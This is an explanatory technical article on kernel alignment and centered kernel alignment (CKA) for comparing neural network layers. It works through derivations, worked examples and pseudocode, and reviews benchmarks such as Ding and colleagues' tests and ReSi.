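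In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) derived a formula for the average error of kernel regression, which depends on the kernel's eigenvalues, how the target is distributed over the eigenfunctions, and the noise. Kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn the parts of the target that lie along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. For handwritten digits, the eigenvalues were very similar whether the task was to separate 0s from 1s or 8s from 9s, but the error fell faster for 0s and 1s, whose labels lay more along the top eigenfunctions. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) also found lower errors for targets aligned with the top eigenvectors.

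### Combining kernels by alignment

Cortes and colleagues used the score to choose nonnegative weights for combining several base kernels into one, K = μ₁K₁ + μ₂K₂ + …. They then trained a support vector machine or a kernel regression on the combined kernel. They compared the results with those from an equally weighted combination, which earlier methods had not consistently outperformed.

Their simpler algorithm, align, gives each kernel a weight proportional to its own centered alignment with the labels, without accounting for overlap between kernels. Suppose K₁ and K₂ are identical, K₃ is at right angles to them, and all three have norm 1 and an alignment of 0.4 with the labels. The algorithm gives all three the same weight, so the duplicated kernel counts twice, and the combination has an alignment of 0.54. The best combination gives K₃ as much weight as K₁ and K₂ together and reaches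 0.57.

The second algorithm, alignf, finds the best mix directly. Let t be the list of products ⟨HKᵢH, yyᵀ⟩, one for each kernel, and M the table of products ⟨HKᵢH, HKⱼH⟩ between kernels. The weights are, up to scale, the vector v with no negative entries that minimizes

vᵀMv − 2vᵀt.

The first term penalizes overlap and the second rewards agreement with the labels. This is a quadratic program, which existing software solves quickly. Kandola, Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (2002) had optimized the uncentered score over mixtures of kernels in *Optimizing Kernel Alignment over Combinations of Kernel*, and found that they needed regularization to preserve the gain on test data.

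In the first experiments the base kernels were Gaussians of different widths, and the data sets had 351 to 1,000 examples. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the two regression tasks and the percentage of wrong answers for the three classification tasks.

| Task | Equal weights | align | alignf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematics (regression) | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.115 |
| Ionosphere (regression) | 0.479 | 0.456 | 0.444 |
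| German (classification) | 25.9% | 25.5% | 24.2% |
| Spambase (classification) | 18.7% | 18.6% | 18.0% |
| Splice (classification) | 15.2% | 15.1% | 13.9% |

alignf was significantly better than equal weights on every task except spambase, by a lenient test at the 10% level. Adding an alignment constraint to the training of the predictor itself brought no significant further improvement on the two regression tasks.

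The second set of experiments classified product reviews as positive or negative, using 4,000 base kernels, each built from the counts of one two-word phrase. The align algorithm lowered the error from 25.8% to 24.3% for books, from 24.3% to 21.4% for DVDs, from 18.8% to 16.6% for electronics and from 20.1% to 17.2% for kitchen goods. Cortes and colleagues did not report results for alignf here because it sets most weights to zero, and such sparse mixtures do not generally beat equal weights on this kind of kernel.

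In an independent comparison, *Multiple Kernel Learning Algorithms*, Gönen and Alpaydın (2011) found smaller gains. They classified proteins by structure, using six descriptions of each protein. Two centered-alignment methods reached accuracies of 79.5% and 79.3%, compared with 78.0% for equal weights and 79.0% for the best method based on uncentered alignment. Methods that combined the kernels nonlinearly reached up to 83.5%.

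### From labels to networks

Researchers still compare kernels with labels. *Scalable and Adaptive Distribution Regression via Random Features* (2026) selects features by their squared inner product with the labels, which is the numerator of uncentered alignment. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) uses uncentered alignment to track how well kernels computed from neural networks agree with the labels during training. The result depended on the matrix norm in the denominator. With the Frobenius norm, the alignment sometimes dipped before the training loss fell, although it should have risen.

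Comparing two networks only requires replacing the label matrix in the formula with the Gram matrix of the second network. The definition and the bound on sampling error still apply because they hold for any two kernels, but the predictor theorems do not, because they concern alignment with labels.

A high alignment between two networks also does not mean that they are equally useful for a task. Let L be a centered Gram matrix of norm 1 with Ly = 0, so that a linear regression from its features explains none of the variance in the labels. Let T be the centered label matrix, also scaled to norm 1, and let K = 0.954·L + 0.3·T. The centered alignment of K and L is 0.95, but K has a label alignment of 0.3, higher than that of any kernel in the table above, while L has a label alignment of 0.

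## How does CKA score the similarity of two layers?

CKA scores the similarity of two layers as the centered alignment of their Gram matrices, both computed from the same n inputs. When the kernel is the dot product, the score is called linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues derived linear CKA from an identity between two ways of comparing layers, through the inputs and through the neurons.

### From input similarities to neuron covariances

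Let X and Y be the centered activation matrices of two layers with p₁ and p₂ neurons. To compare how the layers arrange the inputs, multiply the matching entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ and add up the products. The sum is the trace of XXᵀYYᵀ. Moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged, so

⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖².

The matrix YᵀX has one entry for each pair of neurons, one from each layer. Dividing it by n − 1 gives the cross-covariance matrix, so linear HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances over all pairs. For layers of 512 and 2,048 neurons, the sum has 1,048,576 terms.

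In the four-input example, K and L have eight nonzero entries in the same positions. Multiplying the matching entries gives four 1s and four 4s, which sum to 20. We get the same total from the neurons by summing the squared entries of YᵀX, which has 2 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the sum is 4 + 16 = 20. If we rotate X by 45 degrees, the entries of YᵀX become 1.41, 1.41, −2.83 and 2.83, and their squares still sum to 20. A rotation moves covariance between pairs of neurons without changing the sum of squares, so we don't have to match the neurons first.

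Dividing by the sizes of the two Gram matrices gives linear CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The factors of n − 1 cancel. For the example, the score is 20/(√8 · √68) = 20/√544 ≈ 0.86.

If each layer has only one neuron, linear CKA is the square of the two neurons' ordinary correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 gives a CKA of 0.49. According to Kornblith and colleagues, linear CKA for wider layers is the same as the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier described in 1976, and Tucker's congruence coefficient from 1951.

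### Stretching one axis

Y is X with its second axis stretched by a factor of 2. For a general factor s, the formula becomes

CKA = (1 + s²) / √(2(1 + s⁴)).

| Stretch s | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | limit as s grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.707 |

As Y is stretched, the score falls quickly at first and then levels off near 0.707, because X varies equally along two axes while a strongly stretched Y varies almost entirely along one of them. Deleting Y's first neuron would also give 0.707.

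Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, gives a score of 1 for every stretch in the table. It finds the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly, then a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the narrower layer has no directions left. Averaging the squares of these canonical correlations gives the score. The score is 1 in the example because the first neurons of X and Y correlate perfectly, as do the second neurons, and stretching an axis doesn't affect a correlation. More generally, CCA is invariant to all invertible linear maps, while linear CKA is invariant only to rotation and uniform scaling.

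### Should a score be invariant to invertible linear maps?

The main argument for invariance to all invertible linear maps is that the next layer can undo any of them, just as it can undo a rotation. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (*SVCCA*, 2017) treat a layer as the subspace spanned by its neurons' responses, which no invertible linear map changes. They wanted to compare layers whose neurons have no natural alignment, including layers from different architectures.

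Kornblith and colleagues object that a score invariant to invertible linear maps becomes useless for wide layers. Suppose X and Y are n × p matrices with p ≥ n, and each has linearly independent rows. Then any score s that is invariant to invertible linear maps of its first argument gives s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

The proof constructs an invertible matrix A that maps X to Y. Adding p − n rows to X, each orthogonal to all the existing rows and linearly independent of the other new ones, gives a square, invertible matrix X′. Extending Y in the same way gives Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation give XA = Y. By invariance, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z), so the score is the same for a trained network and for random numbers. Centering reduces the rank to at most n − 1, so centered matrices never meet the condition, but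 the same argument works for them from a width of n − 1.

Suppose two networks each represent a cat, a dog and a truck with two neurons. In the first, the dog is 1 unit from the cat, and the truck is 10 units from the cat at a right angle to the dog. The second swaps the dog and the truck. A linear map can turn any triangle into any other, so every canonical correlation is 1, even though the cat is closer to the dog in one network and to the truck in the other. Linear CKA between the two layers is 0.27.

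In practice, a layer can have more neurons than the dataset has examples. A convolutional layer with 96 channels on a 32-by-32 image has 98,304 activations per input if each channel at each position counts as a neuron. CIFAR-10, the small-image dataset on which Kornblith and colleagues trained their networks, has only 50,000 training images.

Their other objection is that training is sensitive to invertible linear maps. If a linear model learns from a representation by gradient descent, the gap between each weight and its best value shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance along that weight's direction. In the four-input example, both weights learn at the same rate from X, but from Y the second learns four times as fast as the first. By the time the first weight's gap has halved, the second's has shrunk by 94%. Rotating the activations has no such effect, provided the initial weights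 have no preferred direction.

Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, proved a stronger result about networks whose first layer is fully connected and starts from weights with no preferred direction. Under gradient descent, training depends on the inputs only through their dot-product Gram matrix and the labels. Whitening, a linear map that gives every direction the same variance, turns this matrix into the identity when there are at least as many features as inputs, so all inputs become equally dissimilar. If the whitening uses the training and test inputs together, the model's predictions on the test inputs carry no information about their true labels. A similarity score invariant to every invertible linear map would rate the data before and after whitening as identical.

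Wadia and colleagues expect the effect to be minimal when inputs far outnumber features. In that case, a linear model trained to its optimum makes the same predictions with or without whitening. The argument from training therefore concerns what a network will learn from a representation in limited time, and it is consistent with the point that a suitably chosen next layer could undo the map.

Experiments that join two networks support this point. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) connected the lower part of one trained image network to the upper part of another that differed only in its initial weights. The connection was a single trained layer that applies a linear map and adds a constant. With ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, the joined network came close to the original accuracy at most layers, and the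 worst junction reached 80% of it. Some junctions that worked well nevertheless had different CKA scores.

The theorem about wide layers does not make these results trivial, because the connecting layer mixed only channels and applied the same map at every image position, so it had far more data points than channels. The experiments also partly support invariance to rotation alone. When the researchers fitted the connection directly to the activations instead of training it on the task, a rotation did as well on later layers as an unrestricted linear map.

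CKA can also change when the network's function does not, because the Gram matrix can change. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) rescaled channels one by one, with compensating changes elsewhere, and found that CKA changed while the canonical correlations stayed at 1. A low CKA therefore shows that the inputs are arranged differently in the two representations, but not that one is harder for the next layer to use. A score that is invariant to all invertible linear transformations cannot detect even the difference in arrangement once the layer has as many neurons as the data set has examples.

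### A weighted sum over principal directions

Every activation matrix splits into principal directions, the uncorrelated axes along which its activations vary. For direction i of X, let uᵢ be the list of the n inputs' positions along it, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be n − 1 times the variance along it. These are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of XXᵀ. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite linear CKA as

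CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) ).

The overlap ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is 1 if the two directions order and space the inputs identically, possibly in reverse, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. In the example, X has λ = 2 and 2, and Y has μ = 2 and 8 for the same two patterns. The matching pairs contribute 2·2 and 2·8, which add up to 20, as before.

The mean squared canonical correlation uses the same overlaps with equal weights:

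CCA = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p₁,

where p₁ is the width of the narrower layer. Directions with almost no variance count as much as those with the most.

To see the difference, take three uncorrelated patterns over four inputs: a = (1, 1, −1, −1), b = (1, −1, 1, −1) and c = (1, −1, −1, 1). Let layer X have two neurons with activations 3a and b, so that 90% of its variance lies along a. Let layer Y₁ have activations 3a and c, so that it shares X's high-variance direction. Let layer Y₂ have activations 3c and b, so that it shares only X's low-variance direction.

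| Measure | Weight of each overlap | X with Y₁ | X with Y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared | equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA | equal for the directions kept, zero for the others | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear regression, X from Y | variance in X | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Linear CKA | variance in X times variance in Y | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Linear regression fits each neuron of X as a weighted sum of Y's neurons, and the score is the share of X's total variance that the fit explains. The score takes into account the variances of X but not those of Y, so invertible linear maps of Y leave it unchanged, while those of X can change it. Fitting Y from X can also give a different score from fitting X from Y. If X had only the neuron 3a, then Y₁ would explain all of X, but X would explain only 90% of Y₁. Projection-weighted CCA, a variant from 2018, averages the canonical correlations, weighting each by how much of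 X it accounts for. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the correlations and the dot products used to compute the weights makes this average equal to the regression score.

SVCCA keeps each layer's highest-variance directions, enough to cover 99% of the total variance, and then averages the canonical correlations between the two reduced layers. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced the method, regard many of the low-variance directions as noise. In one of their image networks, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 neurons of a layer.

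The cutoff can make the score jump after a small change in the data. If we replace the factor 3 in the table's example by 9.9, the large direction has 98.99% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps both directions and gives 0.5 for Y₁ and for Y₂. At a factor of 10 the share is 99.01%, SVCCA drops the small direction, and the scores become 1 for Y₁ and 0 for Y₂. The cutoff also breaks the invariance to linear maps, because a stretch can change which directions make up the 99%. This effect appeared in the original experiments, where batch normalization, which rescales neurons, slightly lowered a layer's SVCCA similarity to the layer before it.

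Instead of a cutoff, CKA uses weights that rise smoothly with variance. Each weight is the product of two variances, so the weights are more uneven than the variances themselves. In the example, a direction with 90% of the variance determines 99% of the score. Whether this is too much is disputed, since Csiszárik and colleagues found that the size of a principal direction does not directly reflect how much information it carries.

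A method called canonical ridge includes all these weightings as special cases. It replaces each λ with λ/(λ + κ), where κ is a chosen constant, and does the same for μ with a separate κ. When both κ are zero, all weights are 1 and the result is CCA. As both grow, the weights become proportional to the variances and the normalized score approaches linear CKA. Letting κ grow for X while keeping it at zero for Y gives the regression score, with suitable normalization. In the example, λ is 36 for the large direction and 4 for the small one. With κ = 4 on both sides, the weights are 0.9 and 0.5, and the score, normalized as in CKA, is 0.76 for Y₁ and 0.24 for Y₂. Kornblith and colleagues decided against this method for exploratory work because choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation, the number of inputs would bias the resulting estimate, and the extra parameter makes it less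 clear what "similar" means.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" argues that variance is meaningful in trained networks because, for the same image data, networks with different initial weights have similar high-variance principal directions, and therefore similar distances between inputs. In the paper's tests, CKA matched corresponding layers of image networks far more often than CCA did.

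### The Gaussian kernel

CKA uses the same formula with the Gaussian kernel, but the kernel's feature space is infinite, so in practice the score has to be computed from similarities between inputs rather than covariances between neurons. Kornblith and colleagues tried setting the bandwidth σ to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 times each layer's median distance between inputs. Two inputs at the median distance then have similarities of 0.000004, 0.04 and 0.46, so only the closest neighbors count as similar at the smallest bandwidth.

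For the four-input example, the score depends on the bandwidth as follows.

| σ, in median distances | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA of X and Y | 0.992 | 0.924 | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.857 |

CKA with a Gaussian RBF kernel approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows, and the gap shrinks as 1/σ². In *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, Alvarez proved that this holds for all representations. When σ is large, the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) is close to 1 − ‖x − x′‖²/2σ², where the squared distance is ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2x·x′. The theorem depends on centering, which removes the 1 and the terms that depend on only one of the two inputs. This leaves the centered dot-product Gram matrix divided by σ², and CKA does not change when a Gram matrix is rescaled.

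How large σ must be for the Gaussian score to approximate the linear one depends on the eccentricity ρ, the largest distance between any two inputs divided by the median distance. Alvarez bounds the error by a constant times (ρ/σ)², with σ measured in median distances. In experiments with small networks on 12 data sets, the two scores rarely differed noticeably unless σ was below ρ. When σ was a quarter of the median distance or less, the relative difference exceeded 20% on several classification tasks. In wide layers, distances tend to be nearly equal, so ρ is often close to 1 and any σ well above the median distance gives practically the linear score. Alvarez later traced the result to the geometry of the feature space, which becomes a scaled copy of the original activation space as σ grows (*Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, 2026).

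As the bandwidth shrinks, each input becomes similar only to itself, so every Gram matrix approaches the identity and CKA approaches 1 for any two layers that give every input a distinct representation. This effect accounts for part of the 0.992 in the table. A high Gaussian CKA at a small bandwidth is evidence of similarity only if unrelated representations score much lower at the same bandwidth. Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and Gaussian kernels gave similar results in most experiments, and used the linear kernel by default.

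### Computing CKA

The identity behind linear CKA gives two ways to compute it:

```
cka_from_neurons(X, Y):          # one row per input
    subtract from each column of X its mean
    subtract from each column of Y its mean
    return sum_sq(Yᵀ X) / sqrt(sum_sq(Xᵀ X) * sum_sq(Yᵀ Y))

cka_from_gram(K, L):             # any kernel
    for M in K, L:
        M = M - row means - column means + overall mean
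    return sum(K * L) / sqrt(sum(K * K) * sum(L * L))

linear_gram(X):
    return X Xᵀ

gaussian_gram(X, fraction):
    D = squared distances between all rows of X
    sigma = fraction * sqrt(median(D))
    return exp(-D / (2 * sigma^2))
```

Here sum_sq adds up the squares of all entries, and K * L multiplies matching entries. Google's *Demo code for "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"* (2019) checks that the two formulas agree. With 100 random inputs, 10 neurons per layer, and Y equal to X plus equally strong noise, both gave a linear CKA of 0.55761. CKA with a Gaussian kernel, using half the median distance as the bandwidth, gave 0.65483, and the mean squared canonical correlation (CCA) was 0.54312. With unlimited inputs, linear CKA and CCA would both be 0.5. They are higher here because there are so few inputs, a bias that debiased CKA reduces.

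For n inputs and two layers of p neurons each, comparing neurons takes about 3np² multiplications, and *SOTAlign* (2026) gives its memory use as on the order of np + p². Comparing inputs through Gram matrices takes about 2n²p multiplications and stores n² numbers per layer. Comparing neurons therefore takes fewer multiplications when n is greater than about 1.5p, and comparing inputs takes fewer below that. Nonlinear kernels generally require the Gram matrices.

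With 10,000 inputs and 512 neurons per layer, computing CKA from neuron-by-neuron matrices takes about 8 billion multiplications, while using Gram matrices takes about 100 billion. For the convolutional layer with 98,304 activations, Gram matrices are more efficient. With 1,000 inputs, the layer's XᵀX matrix would take up 77 gigabytes in double precision, while its Gram matrix takes up 8 megabytes.

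*Disentangling Mean Embeddings for Better Diagnostics of Image Generators* (2024) gives the running time of CKA as n³ because it computes CKA by multiplying the kernel matrices in full. Summing the products of matching entries avoids the full multiplication.

The Gram route also has an advantage when comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another, because each Gram matrix is computed and centered only once. For two networks with 32 layers each, it requires 64 Gram matrices and 1,024 sums of n² products. The neuron route would need a separate matrix YᵀX for each of the 1,024 pairs.

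## Does CKA give the right answer where the answer is known?

There is no ground truth for how similar two trained networks are, so researchers test similarity measures on cases where they have a reason to expect a particular answer. The reason may be a shared architecture, a difference in behavior or a deliberate difference in training, and a weak reason makes the test less reliable.

### Matching layers between identical networks

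Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same ten-layer architecture but different random starting weights. For every layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in each of the other networks and counted the match as correct if the two layers were at the same position. They left out the output layer, so a random guess among the remaining nine would be right 11% of the time.

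| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.8 of the median distance | 99.3% |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.4 | 99.1% |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.2 | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

Linear HSIC lacks only CKA's normalization, which therefore accounts for the whole gap between 22.2% and 99.3%.

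CCA's 1.4% is far below chance, so it systematically matches layers to certain wrong ones. Width is a likely cause, because the mean squared canonical correlation of two unrelated layers is about the width of the wider one divided by the number of inputs. The first two layers have 16 channels on a 32-by-32 image, or 16,384 activations per input. With 50,000 training images, two unrelated layers of that width would score about 0.33, and two layers of 64 neurons about 0.001.

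The test assumes that layers in the same position should be the most similar. This is reasonable for identical architectures, although training also affects what each layer computes. The assumption does not extend to networks of different depth or width. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) point out in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* that layer numbers cannot determine which layers correspond in such networks.

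Part of the test is also easy because the nine layers have only five different shapes. Picking at random among layers of the same shape would be right 56% of the time. Linear regression did worse than this. CKA did much better, so it must also distinguish layers of the same shape. But the test checks only which score is highest, so it doesn't show whether a CKA of 0.9 means something different from a CKA of 0.7.

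### The same test on transformers

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformer encoders, the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, alternating between attention, which moves information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They compared representations from four points within each sublayer, using 75,804 tokens of English text. All sublayers have the same width, so differences in width cannot distort the CCA results here.

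| Measure | After normalization | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward | After adding to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.4 | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| CCA, mean squared | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 88.5% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression | 78.1% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 36.9% |

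Every measure did far better than guessing (8%), and the Gaussian kernel and CCA's mean squared correlation did slightly better than the rest. Linear CKA, the usual choice, had its worst result on the residual stream, where the Gaussian kernel scored more than 24 percentage points higher. Some of these errors may be mild, because each sublayer only adds to the stream, so neighboring sublayers can be nearly alike.

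CKA revealed one pattern that the other measures did not. After the scaling step, which multiplies each neuron by its own factor, attention sublayers were more similar to each other than to the adjacent feed-forward sublayers, and this was consistent across networks. CCA is unaffected by such rescaling, so its results are identical before and after this step.

### Depth, width and training data

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues also checked CKA against a separate measurement. They repeated the layers of an image network two, four or eight times. Doubling the layers raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but accuracy fell to 93.7% with four repeats and 91.3% with eight. In the deepest network, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that they were doing little. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the activations of each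 layer. Its accuracy rose steadily with depth in the shallower networks, but in the deepest one it stopped rising less than halfway through. This is better evidence than the layer matching, where the expected answer was an assumption.

The other findings were plausible, but nothing outside CKA confirmed them. Wider networks had more similar representations, with scores approaching 1, and early layers reached this level at smaller widths than later ones. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones, and both differed much more from untrained networks. CKA gave similar values within each class and across all images, so class separation alone does not explain the similarity between networks.

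### Does the score follow changes in function?

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed a stricter standard, that a distance between representations should grow when a change affects what a network can do and stay the same when it doesn't. The paper compared 1 − CKA with projection-weighted CCA and with the Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after rotating one representation to match the other as closely as possible.

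The first tests were two informal checks on BERT, a language model from 2018 whose base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons. The first check compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining. Under projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of the same network. Under the Procrustes distance, layers of the same network had to be four or five apart before the two seventh layers were closer than they were.

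CKA did badly on the second check. The researchers deleted the principal directions of a layer one after another, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the remaining directions to predict whether a film review was positive. The probe was 80% accurate on the full last layer, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted the deletions as detected once the distance between the original layer and the reduced one exceeded the distance between layers of networks trained from two different random seeds.

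| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA misses the damage because it weights directions by their variances. With the variances λ₁, λ₂, … in descending order, comparing the original with a copy that keeps only the first k directions gives

CKA = √( (λ₁² + … + λₖ²) / (λ₁² + … + λₚ²) ).

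Suppose the variances of a 768-neuron layer along its principal components fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Deleting the 97% of components with the least variance leaves 23, which hold 52% of the variance. CKA between the original and reduced layers is still 0.99, because it depends on the squared variances, which are concentrated in the first few components.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the comparison is for. Directions with little variance hardly affect the distances between inputs, but a probe can still use information that lies along them. The result therefore matters more for judging whether two layers contain the same information than for judging whether they arrange the inputs alike. The deletions are also artificial, since ordinary training does not remove hundreds of directions from a finished layer.

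### Correlation with accuracy

Ding and colleagues then replaced the informal checks with a numerical one. They took a set of representations that differed in seed, depth or deleted directions, and chose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. For each of the others, they computed its distance from the reference and how much less accurate it was. They compared these two quantities using rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the representations in the same order.

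The language models were ten pretrained BERT base models, 100 copies of one BERT base model fine-tuned with different seeds, and 100 medium-sized BERT models covering ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. The image models were 100 copies of ResNet-14, a small classifier, trained on CIFAR-10.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
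| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe: question answering | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe: film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted directions | Probe: film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds | Antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds | Numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
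| Seed and layer (images) | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.51 | 0.49 | – |
| Seed and layer (images) | Probe: house numbers | 0.37 | 0.36 | – |
| Seed (images) | Corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

CKA scored best wherever the layer varied, though only by small margins over Procrustes. It clearly lost in the tests that deleted directions and in those that varied the fine-tuning seed. In the seed tests, the differences between the three measures were statistically significant at most layers. Projection-weighted CCA has no results for images because the layers had more neurons than there were inputs. The average scores on the language tests were close, at 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA. Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes for its consistency, and the table supports that reason better than it supports a claim of any large advantage.

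The high scores in the first two rows are partly due to depth. A probe's accuracy depends strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed, so any distance that grows with the number of layers between two representations will score highly.

The fourth row contradicts the first informal check, which assumed that a good measure ignores the random seed. The 100 fine-tuned models performed about equally on ordinary test data, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60% on sentence pairs designed to fool a model that relies on shared words. A good measure should therefore respond to the seed in this case, and all three did to some extent, even though they were computed only on ordinary data. So two networks that differ only in their seed are not a safe example of "the same representation", and a measure that rates them as different may be right.

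### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest set of tests, covering 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven data sets of images, text and graphs. The graph networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The text models are BERT, its variant ALBERT and, in a later revision, SmolLM2, a generative language model with 1.7 billion parameters. All comparisons use the last hidden layer, except in the test of layer order.

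| Test | What counts as correct |
|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | More similar models have closer accuracies |
| Output difference | More similar models give closer predictions on each input |
| Label randomization | Models trained with the same share of random labels are more similar to each other than to the rest |
| Shortcuts | The same, for models trained on data in which an added feature gives away the label more or less often |
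| Augmentation | The same, for models trained on data with more or less distortion |
| Layer order | Layers closer together in one network are more similar |

Linear CKA ranked first of the 24 measures on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. It came first on language because it did consistently well, although on BERT with film reviews at least one other measure beat it in each of the six tests. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation for language models. For images they recommend the Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of nearest neighbors that each input has in the two representations.

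The next table gives CKA's results on film reviews before the slash and on MNLI after it. In MNLI, the model has to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first. The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The others measure how well the scores separate pairs of representations within a group from pairs across groups, with 1 for perfect separation.

| Test | BERT | SmolLM2 |
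|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 / 0.18 | 0.48 / 0.22 |
| Output difference | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.52 / 0.08 |
| Label randomization | 0.59 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 0.59 | 0.87 / 0.94 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 / 0.48 | not tested |
| Layer order | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.94 |

With three groups of five models, 30 of the 105 pairs lie within a group, so a measure that couldn't distinguish the groups would score about 0.29 on the separation tests. CKA scored 0.38 for BERT with shortcuts, which is little better.

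CKA's correlation with accuracy differences is erratic. On film reviews it was −0.06 for BERT but 0.66 for ALBERT. Each value comes from 45 pairs formed from only ten models, and pairs that share a model are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger than for 45 independent observations. The assumption behind the test is also weak, because two models can have equal accuracy and make entirely different mistakes. Comparing individual predictions avoids this problem, but as Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge, models with identical behavior may still work differently inside.

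The separation tests work only if the training differences produced distinct groups of models. Klabunde and colleagues checked this by comparing the groups' accuracies and dropped those that overlapped. But for graph networks, each seed drew different random labels, so two models trained entirely on random labels had memorized unrelated answers. It is not obvious that their representations should be similar.

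On the label test for BERT with film reviews, a much cruder measure scored 0.96, against 0.59 for CKA. It reduces each representation to one number, the average cosine between an input's vector and the mean vector, and compares the two numbers. It doesn't compare how the two models represent any particular input, so a measure can succeed on this test by detecting a difference in overall shape.

CKA did best on the layer-order test, which assumes that nearby layers are more similar than distant ones. This assumption is reasonable when comparing whole blocks, as Klabunde and colleagues did for transformers. It would fail inside the blocks, since Kornblith and colleagues found that attention sublayers are more similar to each other than to their feed-forward neighbors.

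### Comparing several layers at once

CKA's poor correlation with accuracy may come partly from looking at a single layer. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, reran the two prediction tests of ReSi with a version of CKA that combines layers. They turn each layer's centered Gram matrix into a matrix of transition probabilities for a random walk over the inputs, multiply these matrices across several layers, and apply CKA to the two networks' products.

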